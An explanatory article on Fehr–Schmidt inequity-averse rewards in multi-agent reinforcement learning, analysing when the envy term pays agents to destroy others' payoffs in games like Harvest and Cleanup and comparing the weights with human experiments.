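# Leveling down: how inequity-averse rewards can be satisfied by destroying other agents' payoffs

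## What an inequity-averse reward is and what leveling down means

An inequity-averse reward is a formula for training agents that share an environment. It takes an agent's payoff and subtracts one penalty if the agent earns less than others and another if it earns more. Researchers took the formula from behavioral economics, where it describes people who dislike unequal outcomes, and use it mainly to get self-interested agents to cooperate.

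Suppose one agent has 10 and another has 4. The poorer agent incurs a penalty on the gap of 6. It can close the gap by earning 6 more, so that both have 10, or by destroying 6 of what the richer agent has, so that both have 4. Both remove the penalty, but earning is better for the poorer agent because it also gains 6. Earning may be slow or impossible, though, and under the formula the poorer agent still gets a higher reward from destruction than from leaving things as they are. Leveling down means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off without making anyone better off.

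### Learning agents and social dilemmas

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions from what it observes) to collect more reward over time. The usual model for several agents is a Markov game. At each step, every agent observes some or all of the current state and picks an action. The actions together determine the next state and each agent's reward. Each agent maximizes its own total reward, usually counting later rewards less, while the others are learning too.

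Extrinsic reward comes from the environment, such as from eating an apple. Intrinsic reward is a term the designer adds to shape learning. An inequity-averse reward is extrinsic reward plus two intrinsic terms that are always zero or negative. Collective return, a common measure of group performance, is the total extrinsic reward of all agents after fines. It excludes intrinsic terms, so destroying other agents' payoffs can raise the reward an agent trains on while collective return falls.

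Most of the work on inequity-averse agents uses sequential social dilemmas, a class of games introduced in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017). In the Prisoner's Dilemma a player cooperates or defects in one move, but these games run for hundreds of steps, so cooperation is a property of a whole policy. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo et al., 2018) extended the definition to any number of players. Given a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting ones, the game is a dilemma if universal cooperation gives each agent a higher payoff than either universal defection or cooperating while everyone else defects, and if agents still have some reason to defect. That reason may be greed, when exploiting cooperators gives a higher payoff than joining them, or fear, when defecting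 among defectors gives a higher payoff than cooperating among them. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) uses closely related conditions and matches them to textbook games. Greed alone gives Chicken, fear alone gives Stag Hunt, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

Hughes and colleagues studied dilemmas in which defection is rewarded immediately and the damage comes later. Reinforcement learners are bad at connecting an action with a delayed consequence. A penalty for inequality is appealing as a training signal in large part because it arrives at about the time someone defects.

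### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

The formula itself is older than any of this. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted a single model for some awkward facts about people in laboratory experiments, who behave selfishly in competitive markets but turn down unfair offers in bargaining and pay to punish free riders. For N players with payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the utility of player i is

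$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

The first term is player i's own payoff. The second, the envy term, has weight α and adds up how far each richer player is ahead of player i. The third, the guilt term, has weight β and adds up how far each poorer player is behind player i. Researchers call these last two terms disadvantageous and advantageous inequity aversion, respectively. "Envy" and "guilt" are just names for these sums and don't imply that the agent has feelings.

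With α = 1, the agent with a payoff of 4 gets a utility of 4 − 6 = −2 when the other agent has 10. It can raise its utility to 10 by earning 6 more, or to 4 by destroying 6 of the other agent's payoff.

Dividing by N − 1 keeps the penalties from outweighing a player's own payoff as the group grows. Fehr and Schmidt call the comparison self-centered because a player compares its payoff with each of the others' and ignores inequality among them. The reference point is equal payoffs, which was a natural choice for experiments in which strangers arrive as equals and draw their roles at random, but is less obviously right for agents with different abilities.

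Fehr and Schmidt restricted the weights in two ways. The first is that β may not exceed α, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt cited as evidence experiments in which subjects ranked pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person.

The second is that β must be at least 0 and below 1. A negative β would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt thought that such people exist, but left them out because they would have had almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments in question. The upper limit follows from a small calculation. Suppose a player who is ahead throws a dollar away. The player loses 1, and the lead shrinks by 1, which saves β. At β = 1 the loss and the saving cancel, so the player would be willing to burn a dollar just to be less far ahead. Fehr and Schmidt found that very implausible. (Giving the dollar to the other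 player shrinks the lead by 2, so β = 0.5 is already enough to make a two-player agent indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over.)

Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α, the weight on being behind. If a player who is behind gives up a dollar, they lose 1 and fall a further 1 behind, so their utility drops by 1 + α. Every dollar this removes from the richer player raises their utility by α. The sacrifice breaks even when it destroys (1 + α)/α of the richer player's dollars, or $1.25 when α = 4. Fehr and Schmidt did not consider this absurd, because behavior in bargaining and public-good experiments suggested that at least some people have weights this high.

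The limit on β rules out one form of leveling down, in which a player burns its own dollar to shrink its lead. The envy term rewards a player for destroying someone else's dollar, and the model sets no limit on α because people really do such things. That is a good reason in a theory meant to describe people, but it doesn't show that a large α is safe in a reward that a designer is free to choose.

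A laboratory game ends with one payoff per person. In a game of a thousand steps, two agents may eat the same number of apples without ever eating on the same step, and a comparison of rewards step by step would show a gap whenever either of them ate. Hughes and colleagues therefore computed the two penalties from a smoothed reward, a decaying running sum of each agent's past rewards:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

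Here $r_i^t$ is agent i's extrinsic reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly past rewards fade. If γλ were 0.9, an apple would count as 1 when eaten and as about 0.35 ten steps later. The agent's reward at each step is its extrinsic reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, which are calculated from the current smoothed rewards. This assumes that every agent's rewards are available for comparison. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, argue that this rarely holds outside a simulation, and instead have each agent estimate the others' rewards from their behavior.

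### Cleanup, Harvest and the fining beam

Hughes and colleagues tested the reward in Cleanup and Harvest, two grid-world games that later work has kept using. Both games have five agents, each of which sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself, and an apple is worth 1.

Cleanup is a public-goods problem. Apples grow in a field that gets its water from a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, which stops completely when waste covers 40 percent of the river. Every episode starts with enough waste that no apples grow. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but it earns no reward for doing so, and while it cleans, the others are in the field eating apples. Each agent therefore does best when another agent does the cleaning, but if none of them clean, there are no apples to eat.

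Harvest is a commons that needs no work to maintain, only restraint. An empty spot regrows an apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 5 percent per step with three or more, 2 percent with two, half a percent with one, and zero with none. Once an agent eats the last apple in a patch, no apples regrow there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. To confirm that both games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues altered the environment to force some agents to cooperate or defect, trained them, and compared the payoffs. In Harvest, for example, they stopped the cooperators from picking apples where few were left.

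Agents in both games also have a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, while a miss has no penalty. Mohamed and colleagues kept both penalties in their seven-agent version of Harvest, which they call Commons Harvest.

The word "fine" is slightly misleading, because nobody collects the 50. A hit lowers collective return by 51, because the agent firing the beam gives up 1 and the agent it hits loses 50, the value of fifty apples. The firing agent therefore gives up 1/50, or 0.02, for each unit of payoff it destroys. The person with α = 4 in Fehr and Schmidt's example would give up to 0.80 per unit, 40 times as much.

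The immediate effect of hitting a better-off agent is therefore leveling down, but the later effects may be different. If agents leave more apples on the ground to avoid being hit, patches survive, and some agents may end the episode with more than they otherwise would. Hughes and colleagues found that envy-averse agents preserved the apples in Harvest, but the fines were huge. In the version of Mohamed and colleagues, inequity-averse agents that received the others' true rewards ended with an average collective return of −1,935, and only the beam can push that total below zero. Whether a hit is leveling down or useful punishment therefore depends on the rest of the episode and can't be determined from the firing alone.

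An agent can also destroy others' payoffs without attacking them. Demir and colleagues warn that when agents can earn unequal amounts even if all of them cooperate, those with lower rewards may defect just to narrow the gap.

### Where the phrase comes from

"Leveling down" is a term from moral philosophy. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, considered the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. If a misfortune leaves the better-off as badly off as everyone else, this view implies that the change is in one way welcome, although it is "worse for some people, and better for no one". In his starkest example, the sighted lose their eyes and the blind gain nothing. Parfit named this the Levelling Down Objection and credited earlier versions to Joseph Raz and Larry Temkin. An egalitarian can reply that blinding people would be wrong all things considered,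 since equality is only one value among several, but the objection is that blinding them would not be good in any way. Parfit also described a view that avoids this objection, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, regardless of how well off others are.

Someone who values both equality and total welfare has a reason not to turn payoffs of 10 and 4 into 4 and 4, because the total drops from 14 to 8. An agent that is behind and trains on the Fehr–Schmidt formula has no such reason, because the formula doesn't include the total. Another agent's payoff enters the formula only through the gap, so a loss of 6 to the richer agent only raises the poorer agent's reward. Hughes and colleagues built a two-player game to isolate this choice. The agents are in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent has a button that removes any apples the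 richer one has not yet collected. Neither agent gets the removed apples, but envy-averse agents still pressed the button.

### Spite and the envy term

Whether such an agent is spiteful depends on the definition. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Their definition covers a general wish to harm, as well as vengefulness and hostility toward a particular group. They are concerned that spite makes destructive conflict between AI systems more likely. Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Why Social Preferences Matter*, use the word more narrowly, for a person who places a negative value on what others receive, whatever the distribution. They distinguish this from inequity aversion, a wish to reduce others' payoffs when these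 are above the equitable level and to raise them when they are below it.

The envy term meets the broader definition of spite only while the agent is behind. In the two-agent case, as the richer agent's payoff falls from 10 to 4, each unit lost adds α to the poorer agent's utility. Below 4, the guilt term applies, and each further unit lost lowers that utility by β. An agent that is spiteful in the narrow sense would keep destroying the other's payoff until it reached zero. Envy and narrow spite can be hard to tell apart in Harvest, where each beam hit takes 50 from the target and often leaves it with much less than the agent that fired.

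Macé and colleagues also distinguish spite from punishment that serves a further purpose. An agent that fines a greedy neighbor because it expects more apples later is not spiteful, even if it fines just as often as an agent whose reward improves as soon as the neighbor's smoothed reward drops. An inequity-averse agent in Harvest may have both incentives.

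## Calculating when the reward pays an agent to destroy

A designer can work out before training whether leveling down raises an agent's reward. The calculation needs the two weights, the number of agents, how many of them are ahead of the agent, and how much the agent must give up to remove one unit of another agent's payoff. It covers a single action and assumes that the other agents carry on as before, so it measures the immediate incentive to destroy and ignores later effects, such as a neighbor learning to eat less after a fine. Except for results credited to a named paper, these calculations come from applying algebra to the Fehr–Schmidt utility, not from the literature.

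### Two players

Write x for the agent's own payoff and y for the other agent's. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time, so the utility splits into two simple pieces:

$$U = \begin{cases} (1+\alpha)\,x - \alpha\,y & \text{if the agent is behind } (x < y) \\ (1-\beta)\,x + \beta\,y & \text{if the agent is ahead } (x > y) \end{cases}$$

While the agent is behind, the other's payoff has a negative weight. Dividing the top line by 1 + α, which doesn't change the agent's ranking of outcomes, gives x − [α/(1+α)]y. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses a utility of the same form, own payoff plus a weight times the other's, and requires the weight to be at least zero to rule out spiteful preferences. By that standard, an inequity-averse agent with α = 5 and β = 0.05 is strongly spiteful while it is behind, with a weight of −0.83, and very slightly altruistic while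 it is ahead, with a weight of +0.05.

The same fraction is the highest price the agent will pay. Giving up c costs it (1 + α)c and removing one unit from the other agent gains it α, so destruction pays when

$$c < \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

The reciprocal of this limit is the break-even rate of (1 + α)/α from Fehr and Schmidt. The limit on the reward an agent will give up per unit it destroys is 0.09 at α = 0.1, 0.5 at α = 1, 0.8 at α = 4 and 0.83 at α = 5. Most of the rise comes at low values of α, so halving a large α does little. For example, going from 4 to 2 lowers the limit only from 0.8 to 0.67.

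The limit stays below 1 however large α is, because an agent that gives up one unit to remove one unit from another agent's payoff becomes poorer without narrowing the gap.

An agent that is ahead has no reason to destroy the other's payoff, because that payoff now has a positive weight. But it can gain by destroying some of its own payoff if β is above 1, because the weight on its own payoff, 1 − β, is then negative. For example, if the payoffs are 10 and 4 and β = 1.2, the agent with 10 has a utility of −0.2 × 10 + 1.2 × 4 = 2.8. If it throws away 6, both agents have 4 and its utility rises to 4.

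This limit is the same in a larger group for an agent that is ahead of everyone, because throwing away one unit shrinks each of its leads by one, and the formula averages those leads. The limit for giving rises with group size. Fehr and Schmidt show that a player who is ahead of all n − 1 others gives a dollar to one of them only if β exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two players and 0.8 for five. A designer who wants the leader of five players to share without throwing anything away therefore has to set β between 0.8 and 1.

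### More than two players

With more players, paying to hurt one agent also changes the payer's position relative to everyone else. Let m be the number of others who are ahead of the agent or level with it, including the target, which must be ahead. Those who are level count because the agent falls behind them as soon as it pays. Suppose the agent gives up c, a small amount, to remove one unit from the target. Then:

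- its own payoff falls by c;
- it falls c further behind m agents, which adds αmc/(N − 1) to the envy penalty;
- its lead over the remaining N − 1 − m agents shrinks by c, which takes βc(N − 1 − m)/(N − 1) off the guilt penalty;
- the target's lead shrinks by one more unit, which takes α/(N − 1) off the envy penalty.

Adding these up and multiplying by N − 1 gives the rule for when destruction pays:

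$$c\,\big[(N-1) + \alpha m - \beta\,(N-1-m)\big] < \alpha$$

The condition reduces to the two-player one when N = 2 and m = 1. The table gives the most payoff that a member of a five-agent group will give up to destroy others' payoffs when β = 0.05.

| Others ahead or level (m) | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
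| 4 | 0.023 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

These limits are lower than the two-player limits because removing a unit from one agent reduces only one of four gaps. The agent in last place has the most to envy, but it will give up the least of its own payoff per unit destroyed, since whatever it gives up puts it further behind all four of the others. The agent in second place will give up the most, because only one agent is ahead of it and shrinking its small leads over the others barely lowers its reward. As α grows, the limit approaches 1/m, so an agent in last place among five never gives up more than 0.25 per unit destroyed.

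The rule so far assumes that the agent can hurt only one other at a time, but some actions hurt many. For example, an agent that eats the last apple in a patch takes future apples from everyone who would have harvested there. If an action removes one unit from each of k agents that are ahead, the right-hand side of the rule becomes kα. When the agent is in last place and the action hits all N − 1 others, the group size cancels and the limit is again α/(1 + α), or 0.83 for α = 5. A designer who looks only at the fining beam could therefore miss the stronger incentive to ruin something that the others depend on more than the agent does.

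### Fehr and Schmidt's condition for punishment

Fehr and Schmidt derived a similar condition for one particular game, which can be used to check the general rule. Each of n players starts with the same endowment and decides how much to contribute to a public good. Every unit contributed pays a to each player, where a is less than 1 but more than 1/n, so contributing raises the group's total payoff but lowers the contributor's own. In a second stage, the players see what everyone contributed, and each can pay c for every unit of income they remove from another player. Selfish players would neither contribute nor punish.

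Now suppose that n′ of the players are inequity averse and the rest are selfish. Fehr and Schmidt call these n′ players "conditionally cooperative enforcers". Their Proposition 5 gives two requirements under which everyone contributes because the enforcers' threat to punish is credible. The first is that contributing suits the enforcers themselves when others do it too, which requires a + β ≥ 1. The second concerns the price of punishment:

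$$c < \frac{\alpha}{(n-1)(1+\alpha) - (n'-1)(\alpha+\beta)}$$

To derive it, they asked whether an enforcer would gain by punishing a free rider slightly less than planned. That enforcer would be ahead of the other n′ − 1 enforcers, who have paid in full, and behind the remaining n − n′ players, who are the free rider and the contributors who don't punish. Substituting m = n − n′ into the general rule gives a bracket of (n − 1) + α(n − n′) − β(n′ − 1), which is their denominator with the terms rearranged, so the two conditions are the same.

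Fehr and Schmidt then applied it to an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, in which members of four-person groups could pay roughly 0.2 for each unit they removed from another member's payoff. A single enforcer needs an α of at least 1.5. With β = 0.6, two enforcers need about 0.8 each and three need 0.45. The required α drops because enforcers who punish together don't fall behind each other by paying. With the mix of weights that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for people, about 61 percent of randomly drawn groups of four would contain enough enforcers.

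The incentive that makes an agent level down also makes its threats believable. In the equilibrium of Proposition 5, everybody contributes and nobody destroys anything, which is the best case for a large α. But this equilibrium depends on conditions that a training environment may not meet. Punishment must be available in any size, because when the norm is g and a free rider gave g_i, each enforcer removes exactly (g − g_i)/(n′ − c) to bring the free rider level with the enforcers. The equilibrium also requires a + β ≥ 1. An agent with α = 5 and β = 0.05 easily satisfies the condition on punishment, but it satisfies this one only if the return a is at least 0.95. At a lower return, it would punish free riders but have too little guilt to contribute voluntarily. Even when both requirements hold, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, although Fehr and Schmidt argue that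 players would settle on full contribution.

Without the second stage, a large α makes cooperation harder. If k players never contribute, Fehr and Schmidt show that the others can sustain contributions only when k/(n − 1) is below (a + β − 1)/(α + β), and this bound shrinks as α grows. A contributor with a high α loses so much utility from earning less than the free riders that it stops contributing. In this game, a high envy weight therefore helps cooperation only if players can destroy each other's payoffs.

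### One shot from the fining beam

Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values for both weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. An agent using their fining beam gives up 0.02 of its own reward per unit destroyed, about a tenth of the lowest limit in the table for α = 5. But the rule assumes that everything the agent destroys reduces the target's lead. The beam removes 50 at once, and few leads are that large, so the effect of a shot has to be calculated in two parts.

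Take five agents. The shooter has a payoff of x, the target has x + d, and the other three are level with the shooter. If the shooter holds its fire, its utility is x minus an envy penalty of (5/4)d. If it fires, its payoff falls to x − 1, the three bystanders are each 1 ahead of it, and the target is 49 − d behind it (for any d below 49). Firing pays when

$$-1 - \tfrac{5}{4}\cdot 3 - \tfrac{0.05}{4}\,(49-d) \;>\; -\tfrac{5}{4}\,d$$

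which holds once d is above about 4.25. A lead of four or five apples is therefore enough. The shot leaves the target about 45 behind the shooter, so the inequality between them is now ten times as large and runs the other way.

At β = 0.05, the guilt term that ought to prevent this has little effect. Of the 5.31 in penalties that the shot incurs at the break-even point, 1 is for firing, 3.75 is for new envy of the three bystanders, and only 0.56 is for guilt over having put the target 45 behind. In this group, each unit of a target's lead reduces the shooter's reward by 1.25, a hundred times the 0.0125 reduction for each unit by which the target trails.

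Raising β helps less than one might hope. At β = 0.6 the break-even lead is 8.6, and at β = 1, the point at which an agent ahead of everyone stops caring about its own payoff, it is 11.3. Even then a shot fired at the break-even lead puts the target almost 38 behind. For a beam that costs C and removes D, the general formula is

$$d^* = \frac{C\,\big[(N-1) + \alpha(m-1) - \beta(N-1-m)\big] + \beta\,(D-C)}{\alpha+\beta}$$

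as long as d* comes out below D − C and the cost is too small to change the shooter's place relative to the agents behind it. The bystanders matter a great deal here. If the other three are well behind the shooter instead of level with it, the cost of falling behind them disappears, and with α = 5 and β = 0.05 the break-even lead drops from 4.25 to 1.25. The agent in second place will fire at a leader who has just one or two more apples.

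Whether a trained agent fires also depends on what else it could do in that step, which is usually to eat an apple. Eating one closes the gap to the target by 1, while a shot closes it by up to 50. In the example with three bystanders level with the shooter, eating an apple raises the shooter's utility by 2.21: 1 for the apple and 1.25 for reduced envy, minus a little guilt toward the bystanders. A shot raises utility by more than that once the target is 6 ahead. At a lead of 49, a shot adds 56.5, about as much as eating 25 apples. Agents in Harvest seldom have 25 apples within reach, and in a depleted patch they may have none.

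Overshooting also gives the target a reason to fire. Suppose all five agents have the same weights and the first shot comes at the break-even lead, where the shooter gains almost nothing. The shot leaves the target about 45 behind each of the other four agents, and it would gain more than 50 by firing at any of them. Each hit creates a far stronger incentive than the one that led to it. This is consistent with the huge fines that Hughes and colleagues saw in Harvest, although we can't tell from the calculation whether retaliation caused them.

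In the Harvest game of Demir and colleagues, the beam takes no points from the target but removes it from the game for 25 steps, and they mention no penalty for firing. The target loses whatever it would have eaten in that time, while the shooter loses only the step it spends firing. Because the shooter gives up very little compared with the target's loss, almost any positive α is enough to make firing worthwhile.

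In their other game, Coins, an agent can gain reward by harming the other. Two agents collect coins of two colors. Any coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but taking a coin of the other agent's color lowers the other agent's reward by 2. A selfish agent takes every coin it can reach and harms the other only as a by-product. For an inequity-averse agent that is behind, the other's coin is worth 1 + 3α, so envy makes taking it more attractive. For an agent that is ahead, the coin is worth 1 − 3β, so it leaves the coin alone only if β is above 1/3. Demir and colleagues chose β = 0.1 by grid search and reported that inequity aversion produced some cooperation in this game. On the calculation so far, 0.1 looks far too small to have produced that cooperation.

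### Rewards over time

The explanation is that the penalties in these games don't fall once. An agent in a sequential game pays them at every step for as long as the gap lasts. The gap is between smoothed rewards, which fade by a factor of γλ at each step, where γ is the discount factor and λ the decay parameter. An apple that an agent eats now adds 1 to its smoothed reward at this step, γλ at the next, (γλ)² at the one after, and so on. The agent also discounts later penalties by γ per step. The total effect of one apple on the discounted sum of smoothed rewards is therefore

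$$1 + \gamma(\gamma\lambda) + \gamma^2(\gamma\lambda)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2\lambda}$$

The apple's extrinsic reward, by contrast, counts only once. As long as the order of the agents doesn't change, each weight is effectively divided by 1 − γ²λ.

The size of this factor depends heavily on λ. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li et al., 2020) used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 for inequity-averse agents trained in small versions of Cleanup. With those values, the factor is about 14.5, so β = 0.05 acts like 0.73. This is only an illustration, since Hughes and colleagues may have used a different λ.

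| λ (with γ = 0.99) | Factor | β = 0.05 acts like | Largest β before a leader prefers to earn less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 14.5 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 33.7 | 1.68 | 0.03 |

This helps explain the small published values of β. Yang and colleagues set α to 0 and β to 0.05. With their λ, an apple is worth only about 0.27 to an agent that is ahead of everyone, so that agent has a strong reason to do something other than eat. It also resolves the puzzle in Coins, where Demir and colleagues used λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. Their β of 0.1 acts like 0.85, well above the 1/3 needed to make an agent that is ahead leave the other agent's coin alone.

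The last column of the table shows a risk for designers, because Fehr and Schmidt's limit of β < 1 becomes the stricter β < 1 − γ²λ. If a designer keeps β at 0.05 and raises λ from 0.95 to 0.99, perhaps to give agents a longer memory, the effective weight rises above 1, and an agent in the lead would rather leave an apple than eat it.

The envy weight grows by the same factor, so α = 5 acts like α = 73. In the two-player case, an agent will then give up as much as 0.99 units of its own reward to destroy one unit of the other agent's, up from 0.83. For an agent in last place among five, the limit rises from 0.21 to just under 0.25, close to the ceiling of 1/m. The change is much larger for small weights that look harmless. With the α of 0.05 that Demir and colleagues used in Coins, the limit would be only 0.05 in a one-shot game, but with their smoothing it is 0.30.

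Smoothing doesn't affect the overshoot, because it doesn't change the ratio of β to α. It makes the extrinsic cost relatively less important. In the beam example with three level bystanders, the break-even lead falls from 4.25 to 3.5. Almost all of the remaining deterrent is the envy that the shooter would then feel toward the bystanders.

Smoothed rewards mainly compare recent rates of eating, not total apples, because with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 an apple loses half its weight in about 11 steps. A smoothed lead of 3.5 corresponds to eating about one more apple every five steps. An agent that started well but has since slowed down may therefore not be a target, while one that has just found a full patch quickly becomes one.

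The factor is harder to apply if the order of the agents changes, because α applies to the steps at which the agent is behind and β to those at which it is ahead. A designer then has to add up the penalties step by step. The beam example avoids this because the shot reverses the order immediately, and the gaps then fade without reversing it again unless new rewards do. The factor is also smaller near the end of an episode, which cuts the sum short. With ten steps left, it is 7.4 instead of 14.5, and on the last step it is 1. Mohamed and colleagues restart the smoothed rewards with each episode, so they don't carry over.

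The third is how the designer adds the penalties to the learning algorithm. Mohamed and colleagues note that a social term can be added to the reward, which also changes the value estimate the agent learns, or to the number that weights each action in a policy update, which changes neither the reward nor the value estimate. The factor applies to the first method, because the agent's objective then includes the discounted sum of all future penalties, but it may not apply to the second.

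### Errors in the printed formulas

The reward equation is worth checking before you copy it from a paper, because Hughes and colleagues misprint the guilt term in the smoothed version. Both quantities in the comparison carry the other agent's subscript, so a program that stores one smoothed reward per agent and follows the equation literally will subtract a number from itself, and the guilt penalty will always be zero. Demir and colleagues print the term correctly.

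*Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same paper, contains the same slip and also multiplies each smoothed value by the agent's reward at the current step. After a fine, the target's current reward is about −50 and its smoothed value has usually turned negative too. Taken literally, the formula multiplies these into a large positive number, so an agent that has just lost 50 counts as far ahead.

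*Role Play* (2024), a paper on agents that adapt to partners with different roles, takes α = 5 and β = 0.05 from Hughes and colleagues but describes the two sums in terms of rewards, not smoothed rewards. If the code does the same, the weights have quite a different effect, because the factor of 14.5 is gone, and there is no immediate incentive to use a beam like the one in Harvest. At any one step the target is ahead by at most the apple it has just eaten, which is too little to justify a shot that lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and puts the shooter behind the bystanders.

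The paper also calls the guilt term a "reward for advantageous inequity". If the term were added instead of subtracted, an agent that is ahead in a two-player game would gain β for every unit it removed from the other, and would keep destroying until nothing was left. All of these mistakes can be caught by testing two agents with smoothed rewards of 10 and 4, α = 1 and β = 0.5. The poorer agent's penalty should be 6 and the richer agent's should be 3.

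## What human experiments say about paying to reduce others' incomes

The weights α and β in an inequity-averse reward come from a model of people, and economists have estimated both many times. They have also run experiments in which people can pay to destroy each other's money, and many do. But the typical estimate of α is far below the 5 that Hughes and colleagues used, and some of what looks like envy is probably a wish to get back at someone who behaved badly.

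### The weights Fehr and Schmidt assumed

Fehr and Schmidt chose their distribution of weights to fit the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects an offer pays a share s to destroy the proposer's share of 1 − s. Under the two-player rule, the responder prefers to reject whenever s is below α/(1 + 2α).

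| α | Assumed share of people | Rejects offers below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | accepts any positive offer |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% of the sum |
| 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |

Fehr and Schmidt put 10 percent of people at α = 4 because every experiment had some responders who rejected offers very close to an equal split, and they considered that share conservative. They estimated β from proposers' offers. About 40 percent of proposers offer half (β = 0.6), another 30 percent offer between 40 and 50 percent (β = 0.25), and the rest offer less (β = 0). The average α is 0.85 and the average β is about 0.32.

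The same distribution gave roughly the right predictions for several market and public-good experiments, though Fehr and Schmidt called this check crude. It failed in the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give away. The model predicts that a dictator with β above 0.5 will give half and any other dictator will give nothing, but in one of the experiments they cite, about 60 percent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggested that guilt about having more may not grow in proportion to the gap.

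They also left intentions out of the formula to keep it simple, though they accepted that intentions matter. This particularly affects α, because a responder may reject a low offer out of dislike for being behind or to punish the proposer for making it, and the fitted α is the same in either case.

### Later estimates

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) collects 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. Most of the studies used students as participants, and all paid in money. Weighting the estimates by their precision gives an average α of 0.467 (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.64) and an average β of 0.331 (0.27 to 0.40). In a two-player setting, someone with the average α would give up at most 0.32 units of their own payoff to destroy one unit of a richer person's.

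The averages hide a large difference between two kinds of experiment. In some, a person's earnings also depend on what others choose, as in the ultimatum game. In others, one person picks from a list of allocations and nobody else does anything. The unweighted figures are:

| Kind of experiment | α, mean | α, median | β, mean | β, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with other active players | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
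| Individual choices | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| All estimates | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least as large as β does not hold in general. Among the 140 pairs of estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi found, α was no larger than β in 83. It tends to be larger in games and smaller in individual choices. Correcting for publication bias reverses the order of the two weighted averages, changing them to 0.34 for α and 0.40 for β. The two weights are also uncorrelated across estimates (0.04).

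About 40 percent of the α estimates are zero or negative, which describes people who are indifferent to or pleased by a richer person's gains. About one in seven β estimates are zero or negative. No estimate puts β above 1, so two decades of experiments are consistent with Fehr and Schmidt's limit on burning one's own money.

Nunnari and Pozzi think α is higher in games because it reflects reciprocity there as well as a dislike of inequality. One study in their collection, by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, added separate terms for reciprocity to the formula and sorted people into three types. Only one type, made up of 12 percent of people, had a positive α, at 0.44. The other two had slightly negative values.

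### Equality or a larger total

The cleanest test of the envy term is a choice in which leveling down costs nothing. Suppose you get 400 either way and decide whether another person gets 400 or 750. Anyone with an α above zero should choose 400 for the other person, because the extra 350 only puts that person ahead of you.

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) used simple games to compare social motives. They found that people cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about reducing differences between payoffs. People were also less willing to sacrifice for others who wouldn't sacrifice anything themselves, and they sometimes punished unfair behavior.

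Engelmann and Strobel (2004) reached a similar conclusion in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, but their subjects were economics and business students. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that such students learn early on to value efficiency. When they gave the choices to people from other fields, the preference for a larger total was much weaker. Even so, the median α of −0.07 in individual choices suggests that a typical person has little desire to reduce the income of a stranger who has done nothing to them.

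### Burning other people's money

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports an experiment in which people could destroy each other's earnings and had a reason to feel unfairly treated. At Warwick University, 116 people played in groups of four, separated by screens. They first bet for ten rounds. Two players in each group, chosen by alphabetical order of surname, received 130 units to bet with in each round, while the other two received 100. The favored pair also got a gift of 500 units at the end. Everyone could see these advantages. The favored players finished the betting with about £11 on average and the others with about £6.

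Each player then made a single anonymous decision about how much of the others' money to eliminate. Nobody could gain from it. Depending on the session, eliminating one unit cost the player 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.25 units. Overall, 62.5 percent of players paid to eliminate someone's money, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings to other players' decisions.

The experimenters had expected a price of 0.25 to stop most of the burning. People did burn less at that price, about 525 units each compared with 940 at the lower prices, but the share who burned anything did not depend on the price. This is hard to reconcile with the formula. By the rule for larger groups, a player in last place among four should burn at a price of 0.10 if α is above 0.43, but at 0.25 only if α is above 3. Under Fehr and Schmidt's distribution of α, the share of such players who burn should fall from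 70 percent to 10 percent. However, this calculation assumes that the others burn nothing, and the subjects had good reason to expect others to burn.

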